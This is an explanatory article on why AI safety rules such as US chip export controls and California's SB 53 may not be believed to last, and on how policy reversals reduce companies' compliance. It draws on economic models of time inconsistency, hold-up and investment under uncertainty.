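# Credible commitment and policy reversal in AI safety regulation

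## AI safety rules and what it takes to change them

AI safety regulation is the set of laws, agency rules, government orders and company policies that aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. These harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Under most of these rules, a company or state accepts a burden now for a benefit that comes later, and only if the rule is still in force. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be slow, impossible or damaging to whoever made it. Many AI safety rules are not credible commitments because a single official, company or vote can change them.

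What arrangements would convince companies and governments that an AI safety rule will outlast the people who issued it? How much room can those arrangements leave for changing the rule if the technology or the danger turns out differently than its drafters expected?

### Chips, weights and the two families of rules

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in the United States (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). It also counts Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as developers of frontier models. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers who want to regulate it need a fixed threshold. California's SB 53,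 a 2025 law included in AGORA's public database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The law's heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs become useful. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Copying weights costs almost nothing, so labs usually keep those of their best models on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Compute means computing power, which for AI means large numbers of specialised chips such as Nvidia's H200.

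An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to control exports, mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and decides which of them need a licence, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does the daily work. BIS can review applications case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses an application unless the applicant overcomes the presumption. A company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is also legally exporting it to that person's home country.

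The rules fall into two groups because chips and models are so different to control. Compute rules govern who may buy, export, use or rent advanced chips. Few firms can make these chips, laboratories can test them, and export law was written with physical goods like them in mind. Model-access rules govern the testing, release or restriction of trained models, and their legal footing in the United States is much weaker. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for model releases. They rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political weight. Export law applies fairly naturally to model weights, but Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear whether a foreigner who merely sends questions to a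 model on an American server has received an "export".

### Costs that come before the benefit

The chip export rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January 2026 is a good example of what compliance takes. An exporter selling H200-class chips to China must certify that US customers will not have to wait longer for theirs, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. A US laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot rent the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from seven countries, including China and Russia.

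Data-centre operators may have to spend money on buildings and cabling to comply with US chip export rules. Since November 2026, chips need a licence if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of raw chip speed used by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, and BIS adds together sites that work as one network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves such customers from the rest.

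Labs bear a different set of burdens. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The company has to hire specialised staff for this work before the first report is due. Labs can also face delays. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the go-ahead for a broad launch came about twelve days later, according to the Center for American Progress.

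If a rule is repealed, a company can recover some kinds of compliance spending more easily than others. Security for model weights keeps most of its value because a lab would want to protect its main asset from theft anyway. Testing staff can move to other work, at some loss. Customer screening and a contract with a chip-testing laboratory are worth little to a firm that no longer needs a licence, and a data centre split in two stays split unless someone pays to rejoin it. A company cannot recover the time lost to a delayed release, or the customers who moved to a rival in the meantime. The less of a cost a company could recover, the more it will want to know how long the rule will last before it pays.

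Obeying an order today differs from durable compliance, which includes costly long-term preparation and lasts through changes of government and market pressure. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from two models, the company obeyed within hours by turning the models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) presents this as the only way to ensure compliance. Rozenshtein explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A system that could do so would have allowed a much narrower response, but it would have taken time and money to build, and no earlier rule had given the company a reason to build it. A regulator can get immediate obedience with a threat, but durable compliance depends on what companies expect the rule to be in three or five years.

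### Instruments, from easiest to hardest to change

Those expectations depend heavily on the legal form of the rule. The table runs roughly from the easiest instrument to change to the hardest.

| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's leadership | In a day | A lab's safety framework |
| Executive order | The president alone | On signature | Trump's repeal of Biden's 2023 AI order |
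| Confidential letter to one firm | Commerce Department officials | In hours | The June 2026 letter to Anthropic |
| Agency rule | The agency, often on White House instructions | Usually months; for export controls, the day of publication | The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China |
| Statute | The legislature, with the president's or governor's signature | Months to years | California's SB 53 |
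| Constitution or treaty | Congress and three-quarters of the states; for a treaty, its parties | Years, though one state can often leave a treaty within months | First Amendment limits on licensing models |
| Hardware | Chip designers and manufacturers | Years | Nvidia's H20, with reduced computing power for the Chinese market |

The top three rows are nearly tied, since in each a handful of people can act within a day. They differ more in whom they bind. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and without a statute behind it the president cannot use one to make private companies seek permits. Courts would quickly block the attempt, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026). The June 2026 order on AI therefore sets up a voluntary scheme, under which developers give the government access to certain models 30 days before other partners.

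A letter carries far more force. BIS can privately inform a company that a transaction poses an unacceptable risk, and under its regulations that notice is enough to require a licence, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier explains. BIS has done this for years with chips bound for China. The letters are confidential, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says they often precede public restrictions. Few people need to agree before BIS sends one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, and the Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls 18 days later, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's alert *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because the letters are secret, other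 companies cannot plan around them or judge how consistently officials apply them. The voluntary scheme has a similar weakness, since the administration still had not published its framework by mid-October 2026, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

Agency rules in this field are easier to change than they appear. An American agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Congress exempted export controls from these steps, so BIS could ease the H200 policy on the day it published the change. BIS filed the remote-access rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect on November 19, with public comments to be taken afterward. According to a BIS (2026) press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Agencies must still submit rules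 to Congress, which has 60 days to use a fast-track procedure to strike them down, but the president can veto the result. Mark and Scher worry that full rulemaking will be too slow for AI. Their concern is reasonable, but the faster route also lets the next officials change the rules just as quickly.

SB 53 took almost nine months to pass, from January to September 2025, and undoing it would take another act of the legislature. The 10^26 threshold is written into the statute, and a state department will review it every year from 2027 but may only recommend changes. Each company writes its own safety framework and can change its commitments as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty to have a framework is therefore durable, but only the company's resolve and any embarrassment from publishing a justification hold it to the promises inside. Legislation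 can also be revised, though slowly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the EU's AI Act that had not yet begun to apply.

Constitutions mostly limit what other instruments can do. If weights or model outputs count as speech, a judge could strike down a licensing rule even if every official wanted to keep it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, and that a well-designed approval scheme would survive either way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and wants speech protections in any licensing regime regardless. The obvious precedent is the 1990s litigation over licences for exporting encryption software, but it produced no ruling that binds later courts.

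Hardware comes last because changing the law does not change chips that have already shipped, except where their maker can alter them through software updates. After a change of government, limits built into the silicon remain in place, and powerful chips exported under looser rules remain abroad.

### Three kinds of reversal

A policy reversal is the withdrawal, suspension, non-enforcement or sudden tightening of a rule that others had begun to rely on. These kinds of reversal differ mainly in who loses money.

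Loosening a rule hurts the companies that prepared to comply with it. BIS published its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to the affiliates of certain listed companies, on September 30, 2025, and suspended it for a year on November 10. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension to January 10, 2027. An exporter that bought software and hired analysts in October 2025 to trace corporate ownership has not needed them for that rule since the suspension began. In early December 2026, it still has to guess whether it will need them in five weeks.

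Suddenly tightening the rules hurts people who relied on the looser ones. The November 2026 rule gives data centres that already sell large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they risk future export restrictions. Those operators had bought chips and signed customers under the earlier rules. The letter to Anthropic similarly hurt a lab's customers, with far less warning. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that interventions aimed at single companies, with few published standards, leave firms dealing with personalities and politics as much as with policy. Sudden tightening can also harm safety, because a company that expects abrupt new demands may hold back from investing in any particular safeguard when it cannot tell which one the next order will require.

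A rule can also stay on the books while officials decline to enforce it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced by press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era licensing scheme for chips and model weights, but the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS removed most of it in November 2026. During those eighteen months, officials could have resumed enforcement with another press release. A year after the announcement, GAO concluded that it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Companies could not safely assume that the whole scheme was gone. Lawyers at Holland & Knight (2026) warned exporters against reading the policy as a blanket safe harbour, because sales to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country still needed a licence. Morrison Foerster describes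 lasting doubt about the parts of the rule that had restated older guidance.

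## Why a promise to keep a rule may not be believed

Companies would have reason to doubt that an AI safety rule would last even if every official able to change it were honest, well informed and devoted to the public good. The argument comes from macroeconomics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) considers a government that shares its citizens' goals and understands how its actions affect the economy. It shows that such a government generally does worse by choosing the best policy afresh each time, which economists call discretion, than by binding itself to a well-chosen rule.

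People decide how much to save, where to build and what wages to accept partly by guessing what the government will do later. Once they have made those decisions, the government no longer has any reason to consider how its choice might have influenced them, so the policy that was best to announce is not the best one to carry out. This problem is called time inconsistency, and people who see it coming will not believe the announcement. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) describes the situation as a game in which today's policymakers and tomorrow's are separate players.

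Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. The government announces that it will never pay for dams there, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But everyone can see that once houses stand there, paying for dams will be better than letting the houses flood. So people move in, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees. A law against building houses there would have prevented this.

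Kydland and Prescott's other short example is patents. Before an invention exists, the government wants to promise a patent because the prospect of monopoly profit encourages research. Once the invention exists, the patent only keeps its price high, and society would gain if everyone could copy it. A government that reconsidered after each invention would cancel the patent, and inventors who expected this would stop inventing. Few people would seriously propose such a system, so economists ask how long patents should last, not whether to honour them.

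On the flood plain the government ends up softer than it promised, and with patents it ends up harsher. AI regulation involves both temptations.

### The inflation model

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) works out in detail a third example from Kydland and Prescott. Workers and companies fix wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so companies hire more people and output rises. The government likes this because income taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below its efficient level, but it also dislikes inflation.

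Barro and Gordon wrote the model in terms of unemployment. Angeletos, in *Inflation traps, and rules vs. discretion*, a set of MIT lecture notes, uses output instead. If each point of surprise inflation adds one point of output, the government wants to make this sum as small as possible:

(p − e − k)² + a·p²

Here p is inflation, e is the inflation people expected when they set wages, k is the extra output the government wants above the normal level, and a is how much it minds inflation. Squaring makes large misses disproportionately costly. People settle on e first and the government picks p second. With a = 1 and k = 2, the possible outcomes are:

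| Outcome | Expected inflation (e) | Actual inflation (p) | Cost of missing the output target | Cost of inflation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps a zero-inflation rule | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| It springs one surprise after people believe the promise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It has discretion and people know it | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| It insists on zero when people expect 2 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

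When the government keeps the rule, inflation is zero and no one is surprised, so output stays at its normal level. That is 2 below what the government wants, so its loss is 2 squared, or 4, with nothing added for inflation.

Now suppose people believe the promise of zero inflation and the government is free to break it. Its best choice is inflation of 1. Output rises by 1, which halves the shortfall and reduces the resulting loss from 4 to 1. The inflation itself adds a loss of 1, so the total is 2, the lowest in the table. In a companion paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) call the gain from breaking the rule the temptation, which here is 4 minus 2, or 2.

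People can do this arithmetic too. If they expect inflation of e, the government's best response is (e + 2)/2, so it will choose 1.5 if they expect 1, and 1.75 if they expect 1.5. The government chooses the inflation people expect only at 2, where the harm from slightly more inflation would equal the benefit of the extra output. Inflation then surprises no one, so output is back at its normal level, which gives a loss of 4 as before, and inflation of 2 adds another 4.

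Everyone prefers a cost of 4 to a cost of 8, but neither the government nor a single union can achieve it alone. If the government held inflation at zero while wages already assumed inflation of 2, labour would become expensive, companies would cut jobs, and the cost would be 16. A single union that settled for lower wages, trusting in zero inflation, would lose purchasing power and change nothing, because one wage agreement among thousands does not affect national policy. A new announcement would not help either, because the government has no way to give up its choice of inflation after wages are set. If people believed its promise of zero, it would go on to choose 1. Barro and Gordon compare advising such a government to keep prices stable to advising companies to produce more from the same inputs.

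The formulas in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014) put the surprise ahead of the rule and the rule ahead of discretion for any positive a and k. If k were zero, the government would be content with normal output, so it would have no temptation to break its promise, and people would believe it. The model covers only one round. If the game repeats, a government may keep its word to protect its reputation.

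### A promised safety rule as inflation policy

Each term has a counterpart in AI regulation.

| Term | Monetary policy | AI safety regulation |
|---|---|---|
| p | Inflation | How far the government ends up relaxing its announced rule |
| e | Inflation that people expect when they set wages | Relaxation that developers expect when they decide what to spend on compliance |
| k | Extra output the government wants | Extra lead over a rival country that the government wants |
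| a | How much it minds inflation | How much it minds the added danger of a looser rule |

Suppose a government announces that from next year no developer may release a frontier model without three months of outside testing. Labs that believe this hire testers, secure their weights and plan their releases around the delay. A year later, a rival country's labs are close behind. Waiving the tests would put domestic models into use three months sooner than planned, and the labs' preparations would keep the added danger modest, so the government waives the tests.

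Labs that expect the waiver never hire the testers. They plan for the earlier release date, so the waiver doesn't speed up release beyond what they had already assumed, and the models go out with weaker safeguards. Enforcing the rule at that point would be even worse, because the unprepared labs would have nothing they could legally release for months. This is the row with a loss of 16, and it matches the flood plain example once the houses have been built. The government therefore waives the tests and ends up with a loss of 8.

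Caring less about the danger does not help such a government. If a falls to one half, discretion leads to a relaxation of 4 and a total loss of 12, and the lead is no larger than before. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences likewise points out that policymakers who care a lot about unemployment and little about inflation get more inflation and the same unemployment.

The model fits AI regulation least well in its treatment of expected policy changes. In the model, fully expected inflation does not raise output, but a fully expected waiver still saves labs time and money. A country could therefore gain some speed from discretion, and the true loss may be lower than 8. The size of its lead would depend on the rival's response. If the rival also foresaw the waiver and loosened its own rules, both countries would face more risk and neither would gain a lead.

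### Once the money is spent

The patent example applies when a company has spent money on something it cannot easily use elsewhere. The other party can then demand better terms without the company withdrawing its investment, which economists call the hold-up problem. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) illustrate it with a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. The owner rents the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 for running it. Once the press is installed, the next-best customer would pay at most $3,500. The publisher can claim that business is bad and offer slightly more than that, and the owner is better off accepting. An owner who worries about this beforehand will buy a less specialised machine or none.

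Governments can do the same through taxes. In the Academy's example, a government can tax either wages or the income from savings. People would save less if they expected a heavy tax on that income. Once they have saved, the tax can no longer discourage that saving, so the government does the least damage by taking all the income from savings before it taxes wages. People foresee this, save nothing, and pay higher taxes on their wages instead.

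Public utilities are the best-documented case because a power station is expensive, lasts for decades and cannot move. Blackman and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, observe that a regulator can reverse a promise about prices far more easily than a company can reverse an investment. In the 1970s and 1980s, American state regulators repeatedly ruled that utilities had spent imprudently on nuclear plants and refused to let them charge customers for part of the cost. A 1987 estimate put the disallowed costs at $2–3 billion, with a projected rise to $5–6 billion, about 6% of what utilities had invested in such plants since 1974. Even a regulator who weighed customers and shareholders equally would be tempted to hold prices down, since customers gain more from a price near running costs than shareholders lose. Public ownership does not remove the problem,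 according to Spiller and Savedoff (1999), in *Government Opportunism and the Provision of Water*. Governments also hold prices too low for public water companies, so service deteriorates and the public becomes even less willing to support the companies.

For AI, the sunk assets are data centres, chips and trained models. A lab that has paid to train a model will accept more tests, access for government agencies, limits on who may use the model, or almost any other new condition, as long as it is still better off than if it shelved the model. Chips are less exposed because their owner can sell them or rent them out. But compute rules limit who may buy or rent them, so each tightening lowers the value of the owner's alternatives and weakens its position against the next demand. The data-centre operators to whom BIS gave 90 days in November 2026 were in much the same bargaining position as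 the press owner, although BIS had a security reason for its demand and no money went to the government.

Blackman and Zeckhauser think regulators have kept their promises mainly because they need future investment. Investors who lose money on one plant will charge more for the next or refuse to build it. Blackman and Zeckhauser therefore recommend technologies that need small, repeated investments, so that the regulator always has future investment to lose. By that standard, AI investors are better protected than nuclear investors, because labs train new models and replace chips every few years. The protection is weaker when officials expect to leave office before the next investment decision, or when they would welcome less investment.

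### Where AI differs from inflation

A promise about the level of AI safety is harder to believe than one about inflation because it is harder to check. Statistical offices publish inflation every month, so people soon learn whether the government broke its promise. Nobody publishes a monthly figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so if an agency relaxed a rule by testing less thoroughly or granting more exemptions, years might pass before any harm revealed it. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them.

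The inflation model also assumes that everyone has the same preferences, whereas people disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. Some reversals therefore involve no time inconsistency, such as when an election brings in officials who never thought the rule was justified. A company has to consider that possibility as well as the risk that the officials who wrote the rule will be tempted to abandon it.

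The number of companies a rule covers also affects whether a promise to keep it is believed. In Barro and Gordon's model, there are so many wage-setters that each ignores its own effect on policy. Frontier AI regulation covers only a few companies, and each knows that its choices affect what the government will do. If the three leading labs all fail to prepare for a testing rule, enforcing it would halt the country's frontier releases, and the labs know this. Banking regulators face a similar problem when they promise never to rescue very large banks. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* includes bank regulation among its main examples.

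Having few companies can also make the promise more believable, because they may want the rule themselves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Both gain when the other invests in safety, but neither can guarantee its own investment. In some cases a legal minimum makes the product safer and leaves both companies better off, and they would pay to have it. But if the minimum is too low, the first company cuts its own safety spending, and the product can end up less safe than with no rule. So a government that weakens its rule may do worse than one that never issued it.

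The strongest objection is that evidence about AI changes. A rule that was sensible in January may turn out to be pointless or far too weak by June, and a government that reverses it may simply have learned something. The inflation model can accommodate this. Barro and Gordon note that the ideal inflation rate need not be zero, so we can let the ideal amount of relaxation be r, which changes as evidence arrives and is visible to everyone. Discretion still overshoots the ideal by 2 and still produces a loss of 8. A rule fixed at zero produces a loss of 4 plus r squared, so it is worse than no commitment if the evidence moves r more than 2 from zero in either direction. A commitment to set the rule at r always produces a loss of 4.

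Time inconsistency is therefore an argument for the government to commit to a procedure for changing the rule. The procedure would set out what evidence counts, who assesses it, what the government must publish, and how much notice companies get. Outsiders can check whether an agency ran its tests and published its reasons even if they cannot measure the risk itself. The procedure can also specify that a lab's failure to prepare is not grounds for relaxing the rule, which removes the incentive to stay unprepared in the hope of an exemption. Kydland and Prescott proposed a similar procedure in 1977, under which changes to monetary and fiscal rules would take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. Two years would be far too long for frontier AI, but a shorter delay could serve the same purpose.

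Regulators need to be careful about what they count as evidence for changing a rule. Kydland and Prescott simulated officials who adjusted an investment tax credit, watched how companies responded, and adjusted it again. In one run the economy improved for two rounds, then deteriorated until it was worse than if they had left the credit alone. In another the swings grew with every revision. The officials treated companies' behaviour as independent of their policy when it was partly a response to it. An AI regulator that loosens a rule because few labs have complied makes the same mistake. New findings about what models can do are a much better reason to loosen it.

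*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a more formal case for a rule that changes with the evidence. In its model, a company scales up a technology that may prove harmful, and nobody can undo the scaling. The company and the regulator both learn from use of the technology and from the passage of time, but the company may know more and may care less about harm to others. The regulator can tax the company, cap its scaling or do both. A cap on how fast the company may scale, which the regulator adjusts as it learns, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. Among the policies with that guarantee, the adjustable cap is the only one the regulator will still want to keep at every later date. If the regulator also rewarded the company for scaling towards the cap, for example, it would later want to cancel the reward.

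A government that used such a cap would have no promise to break if it only wanted to balance the technology's benefits against its harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator has no rival country to beat, so in terms of the inflation model its k is zero and the temptation disappears. A government in a race has a reason to interpret the evidence in the technology's favor, and a procedure will restrain it only if someone else can check that interpretation.

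## How policy reversals reduce compliance

Companies judge a new rule partly by what happened to earlier ones. A lab that has seen officials suspend one rule and stop enforcing another will doubt that a third will last, and if its doubt is strong enough, preparing to comply becomes a bad investment.

### One lab's decision

Suppose a government announces that every frontier model must pass outside safety tests starting next year. A lab can prepare now at a cost of 100. If it waits and the rule survives the year, it pays 140, which is the same 100 plus a late fine of 40. If it waits and the government repeals the rule, it pays nothing.

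Let p be the lab's estimate of the chance that the rule survives. Waiting costs 140 × p on average, while preparing costs 100 either way. The lab therefore prepares early only if p is above 100/140, or about 0.71. A lab that puts the rule's chances at 60% will wait, even though it expects the rule to survive.

The lab estimates p from experience. Suppose it starts with a Beta(9,1) prior, as if it had seen nine of ten earlier rules last, so p is 9/10. Each repeal adds one to the total number of rules but not to the number that lasted, so p falls to 9/11, then 9/12, then 9/13.

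| Repeals seen | Estimated chance that the next rule survives | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of waiting if the fine survives repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 126 | 130 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 115 | 122 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 105 | 115 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 97 | 109 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 90 | 104 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 84 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 79 | 96 |

After the third repeal, waiting costs a lab less than preparing for a new rule, so the lab no longer complies early, even though the fine has not changed and the lab may well think the rule is a good one.

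A lab with less history stops complying sooner. If its starting belief of 0.9 carries the weight of one past rule instead of ten, a single repeal lowers it to 0.45. This may be the more realistic case, since AI regulation is only a few years old. Rules that last raise p again, and in the table's example two of them would undo the damage of the third repeal. But that recovery is slow, because a government needs a full year to show that it has kept a rule, while a repeal can take a day.

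The last column of the table differs only in that the lab owes the fine once it misses a preparation deadline, even if the rule is later repealed. Waiting costs 140 if the rule lasts and 40 if it does not, so the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.6. The lab keeps preparing through four repeals and is indifferent at the fifth. A regulator could instead raise the fine. After three repeals, it would need a fine of about 45 to get the lab to prepare, and about 11 more for each further repeal.

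The threshold also depends on how much of its spending the lab can recover. If half keeps its value after a repeal, the threshold drops to 0.56. A lab that doubts a rule will last will therefore keep paying for weight security, which is useful even without the rule, long after it stops paying for tests and reports that only the rule requires.

### Rivals, inspectors and paperwork

After a repeal, a lab that prepared for the rule has spent money on compliance, while a rival that waited still has that money for chips or researchers. Postponements have a similar effect, and the European Commission's proposal to delay parts of the AI Act favours companies that had not yet prepared for them. While the rule was in force, the prepared lab had a selfish reason to defend it, because it had already paid to comply and its rival had not. The repeal removes that reason, and if officials propose the rule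 again, the lab may well join its rival in opposing it.

*Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (Rodrik, 1989) describes how doubt about whether a trade reform will last can lead to its reversal. Companies that move into exporting because of the reform lobby to keep it, so the more of them invest, the less likely the government is to reverse it. If investors expect the reform to fail, they hold back, no such lobby forms, and the government may abandon a reform it had intended to keep.

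This can happen with very few companies. With four labs, for example, a rule might have a 50% chance of surviving if none of them prepares, plus 10 percentage points for each lab that does. If three labs prepare, the rule has an 80% chance without the fourth. Waiting would then cost the fourth lab 112 on average, more than preparing, so it prepares too. If only two others prepare, the chance is 70% and waiting costs 98, less than preparing, so the lab waits. Either all four labs end up preparing and the rule has a 90% chance of surviving, or none do and it has a 50% chance. One lab's decision to wait can shift the industry from the first outcome to the second.

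Regulators also lose capacity during a suspension, because people who can test frontier models can easily find other work and some of them will leave. If the rule comes back, the agency will catch fewer of the labs that ignored it. Suppose it catches half. The average fine falls to 20 and waiting costs 120 if the rule survives, so the threshold rises to 0.83 and a single repeal is enough to end early compliance.

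Labs also have a cheaper way to look prepared. Suppose a lab can escape the fine by spending 20 to publish a policy and appoint a responsible officer, and can put off the real work, which costs 100, until it knows the rule has survived. The expected cost is 20 + 100p, which is lower than the cost of either real preparation or waiting when p is between 0.5 and 0.8. In the example, the lab switches to paperwork at the second repeal and stops doing even that at the ninth. Until the ninth repeal, an official who counted published safety frameworks would see full compliance.

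Compute rules also affect the foreign buyers to whom they deny chips. A buyer who expects supply to be repeatedly cut off and restored will pay for a second source and keep it when the rule loosens. Chinese companies have responded to American chip controls partly by doing this. A reversal can also release the other side from its own promises. Iran began to exceed the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in 2019, a year after the United States left it.

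These calculations use invented numbers, so they show how each effect could work but not how large it is. To estimate the size of each effect, we need evidence from fields with longer records.

### Investment when policy may change

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, 1994) treats the chance to make an irreversible investment as an option, which a company can use now or hold until it knows more. Investing uses up the option, so an investment has to be worth its cost plus the value of being able to wait.

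Suppose a lab with untested models had to make a final decision today, and would lose 500 in sales if it did not prepare and the rule survived. It would prepare if p, the probability that the rule survives, were above 0.2. Being able to catch up later for 140 raises that threshold to 0.71. If p is one half, waiting costs 70 on average and preparing costs 100, so the option to wait is worth 30.

Rodrik turns this reasoning into a formula for risk-neutral investors. The extra annual return they require is the yearly chance of reversal multiplied by the combined cost of moving capital in and, after a reversal, out again. If those costs come to three-quarters of the capital, a 10% chance of reversal has the same effect as a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the annual return. With the same costs, a reform that raised returns by 10 points would reduce investment if investors thought the yearly chance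 of its reversal was above 13.3%.

Rodrik also finds that small reforms may have no effect, because the gains they offer never cover investors' cost of moving their capital. A safety rule that a government phases in cautiously could fail for the same reason. He also finds that if a reversal is small enough, investors who have already moved will stay. A lab that has built a secure facility would probably keep using it, so a government that abandons a rule before labs have built much loses more than one that abandons it later.

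Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) measured how companies behave when policy becomes less predictable. They built an index of uncertainty by counting articles in ten American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and policy together, and had trained readers check the computer's choices on a sample of about 12,000 articles. They then compared companies that depend heavily on federal purchases with companies that do not, using quarterly data on more than 21,000 listed US firms from 1985 to 2012. The index rose steeply between 2006 and 2012. For a firm that sells a quarter of its output to the government, the estimates imply that this rise caused a one-time drop of 0.68 percentage points in the investment rate, which had a median of 4.2%, and lowered annual employment growth by 4.6 points. The effect on sales was not statistically significant. These results are what one would expect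 if companies were postponing commitments while running their existing business as usual.

The result is good evidence that uncertainty delays spending, but only indirect evidence about repeals. The index rises with elections, wars and budget disputes as well as with doubts about particular rules. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect bad economic news, although they think this fits poorly with the differences between firms. More specific measures of uncertainty about health care and financial regulation were also associated with lower investment in those industries, though the implied effect was modest in most industries other than health care.

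### Carbon prices and solar plants

Climate policy is a closer match for AI safety because it asks companies to pay now to reduce a harm to everybody. In *Credible carbon policy*, Helm, Hepburn and Mash (2003) argue that it has a credibility problem because governments have several aims, energy investments are irreversible, and governments can go back on their commitments. A carbon tax has the same weakness as a patent because once it has persuaded companies to build low-carbon plants, the government can cut it to lower energy prices or win votes, as Mash, Helm and Hepburn point out in *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (2003).

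Australia's carbon price lasted two years, from July 2012 to July 2014. Before it began, Tony Abbott promised to repeal it, and he did so as prime minister. The repeal followed a change of government rather than a broken promise, but a company choosing a power station that would run for thirty years faced the same risk in either case. Investors faced the threat of repeal from the beginning, so we cannot measure its effect by comparing investment before and after doubts arose.

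A few large companies can make a promised carbon tax more believable by publicly committing to clean technology first. *Strategic Commitments to Decarbonize*, by Acharya, Engle and Wang, models a government that cannot pay enough in green subsidies, so it encourages green technology by promising a future carbon tax higher than the damage emissions do. Once companies have invested, the government would like to lower the tax. If large companies commit first, the tax does less harm to the economy and the government needs a lower rate to persuade the rest, both of which make the promise easier to keep. If politics keeps the tax too low, however, these commitments cannot improve the outcome and may make it worse.

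Spain is the best-documented case of a government that changed the terms after companies had invested. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, a 2007 decree offered renewable energy producers subsidies and guaranteed prices, and Spain repealed it in 2013 and 2014. Investors could not move their solar and wind plants or recover what they had spent. Foreign investors had one protection, the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets them take a government to arbitration. Euronews (2022) reported that they had brought 51 claims worth €8 billion by the end of 2022. The Transnational Institute, a campaign group that opposes the treaty, counted 27 decisions, 21 of them in favour of the investors. According to Silván and Manzanedo (2025), in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*, investors who went to Spanish courts lost virtually every case.

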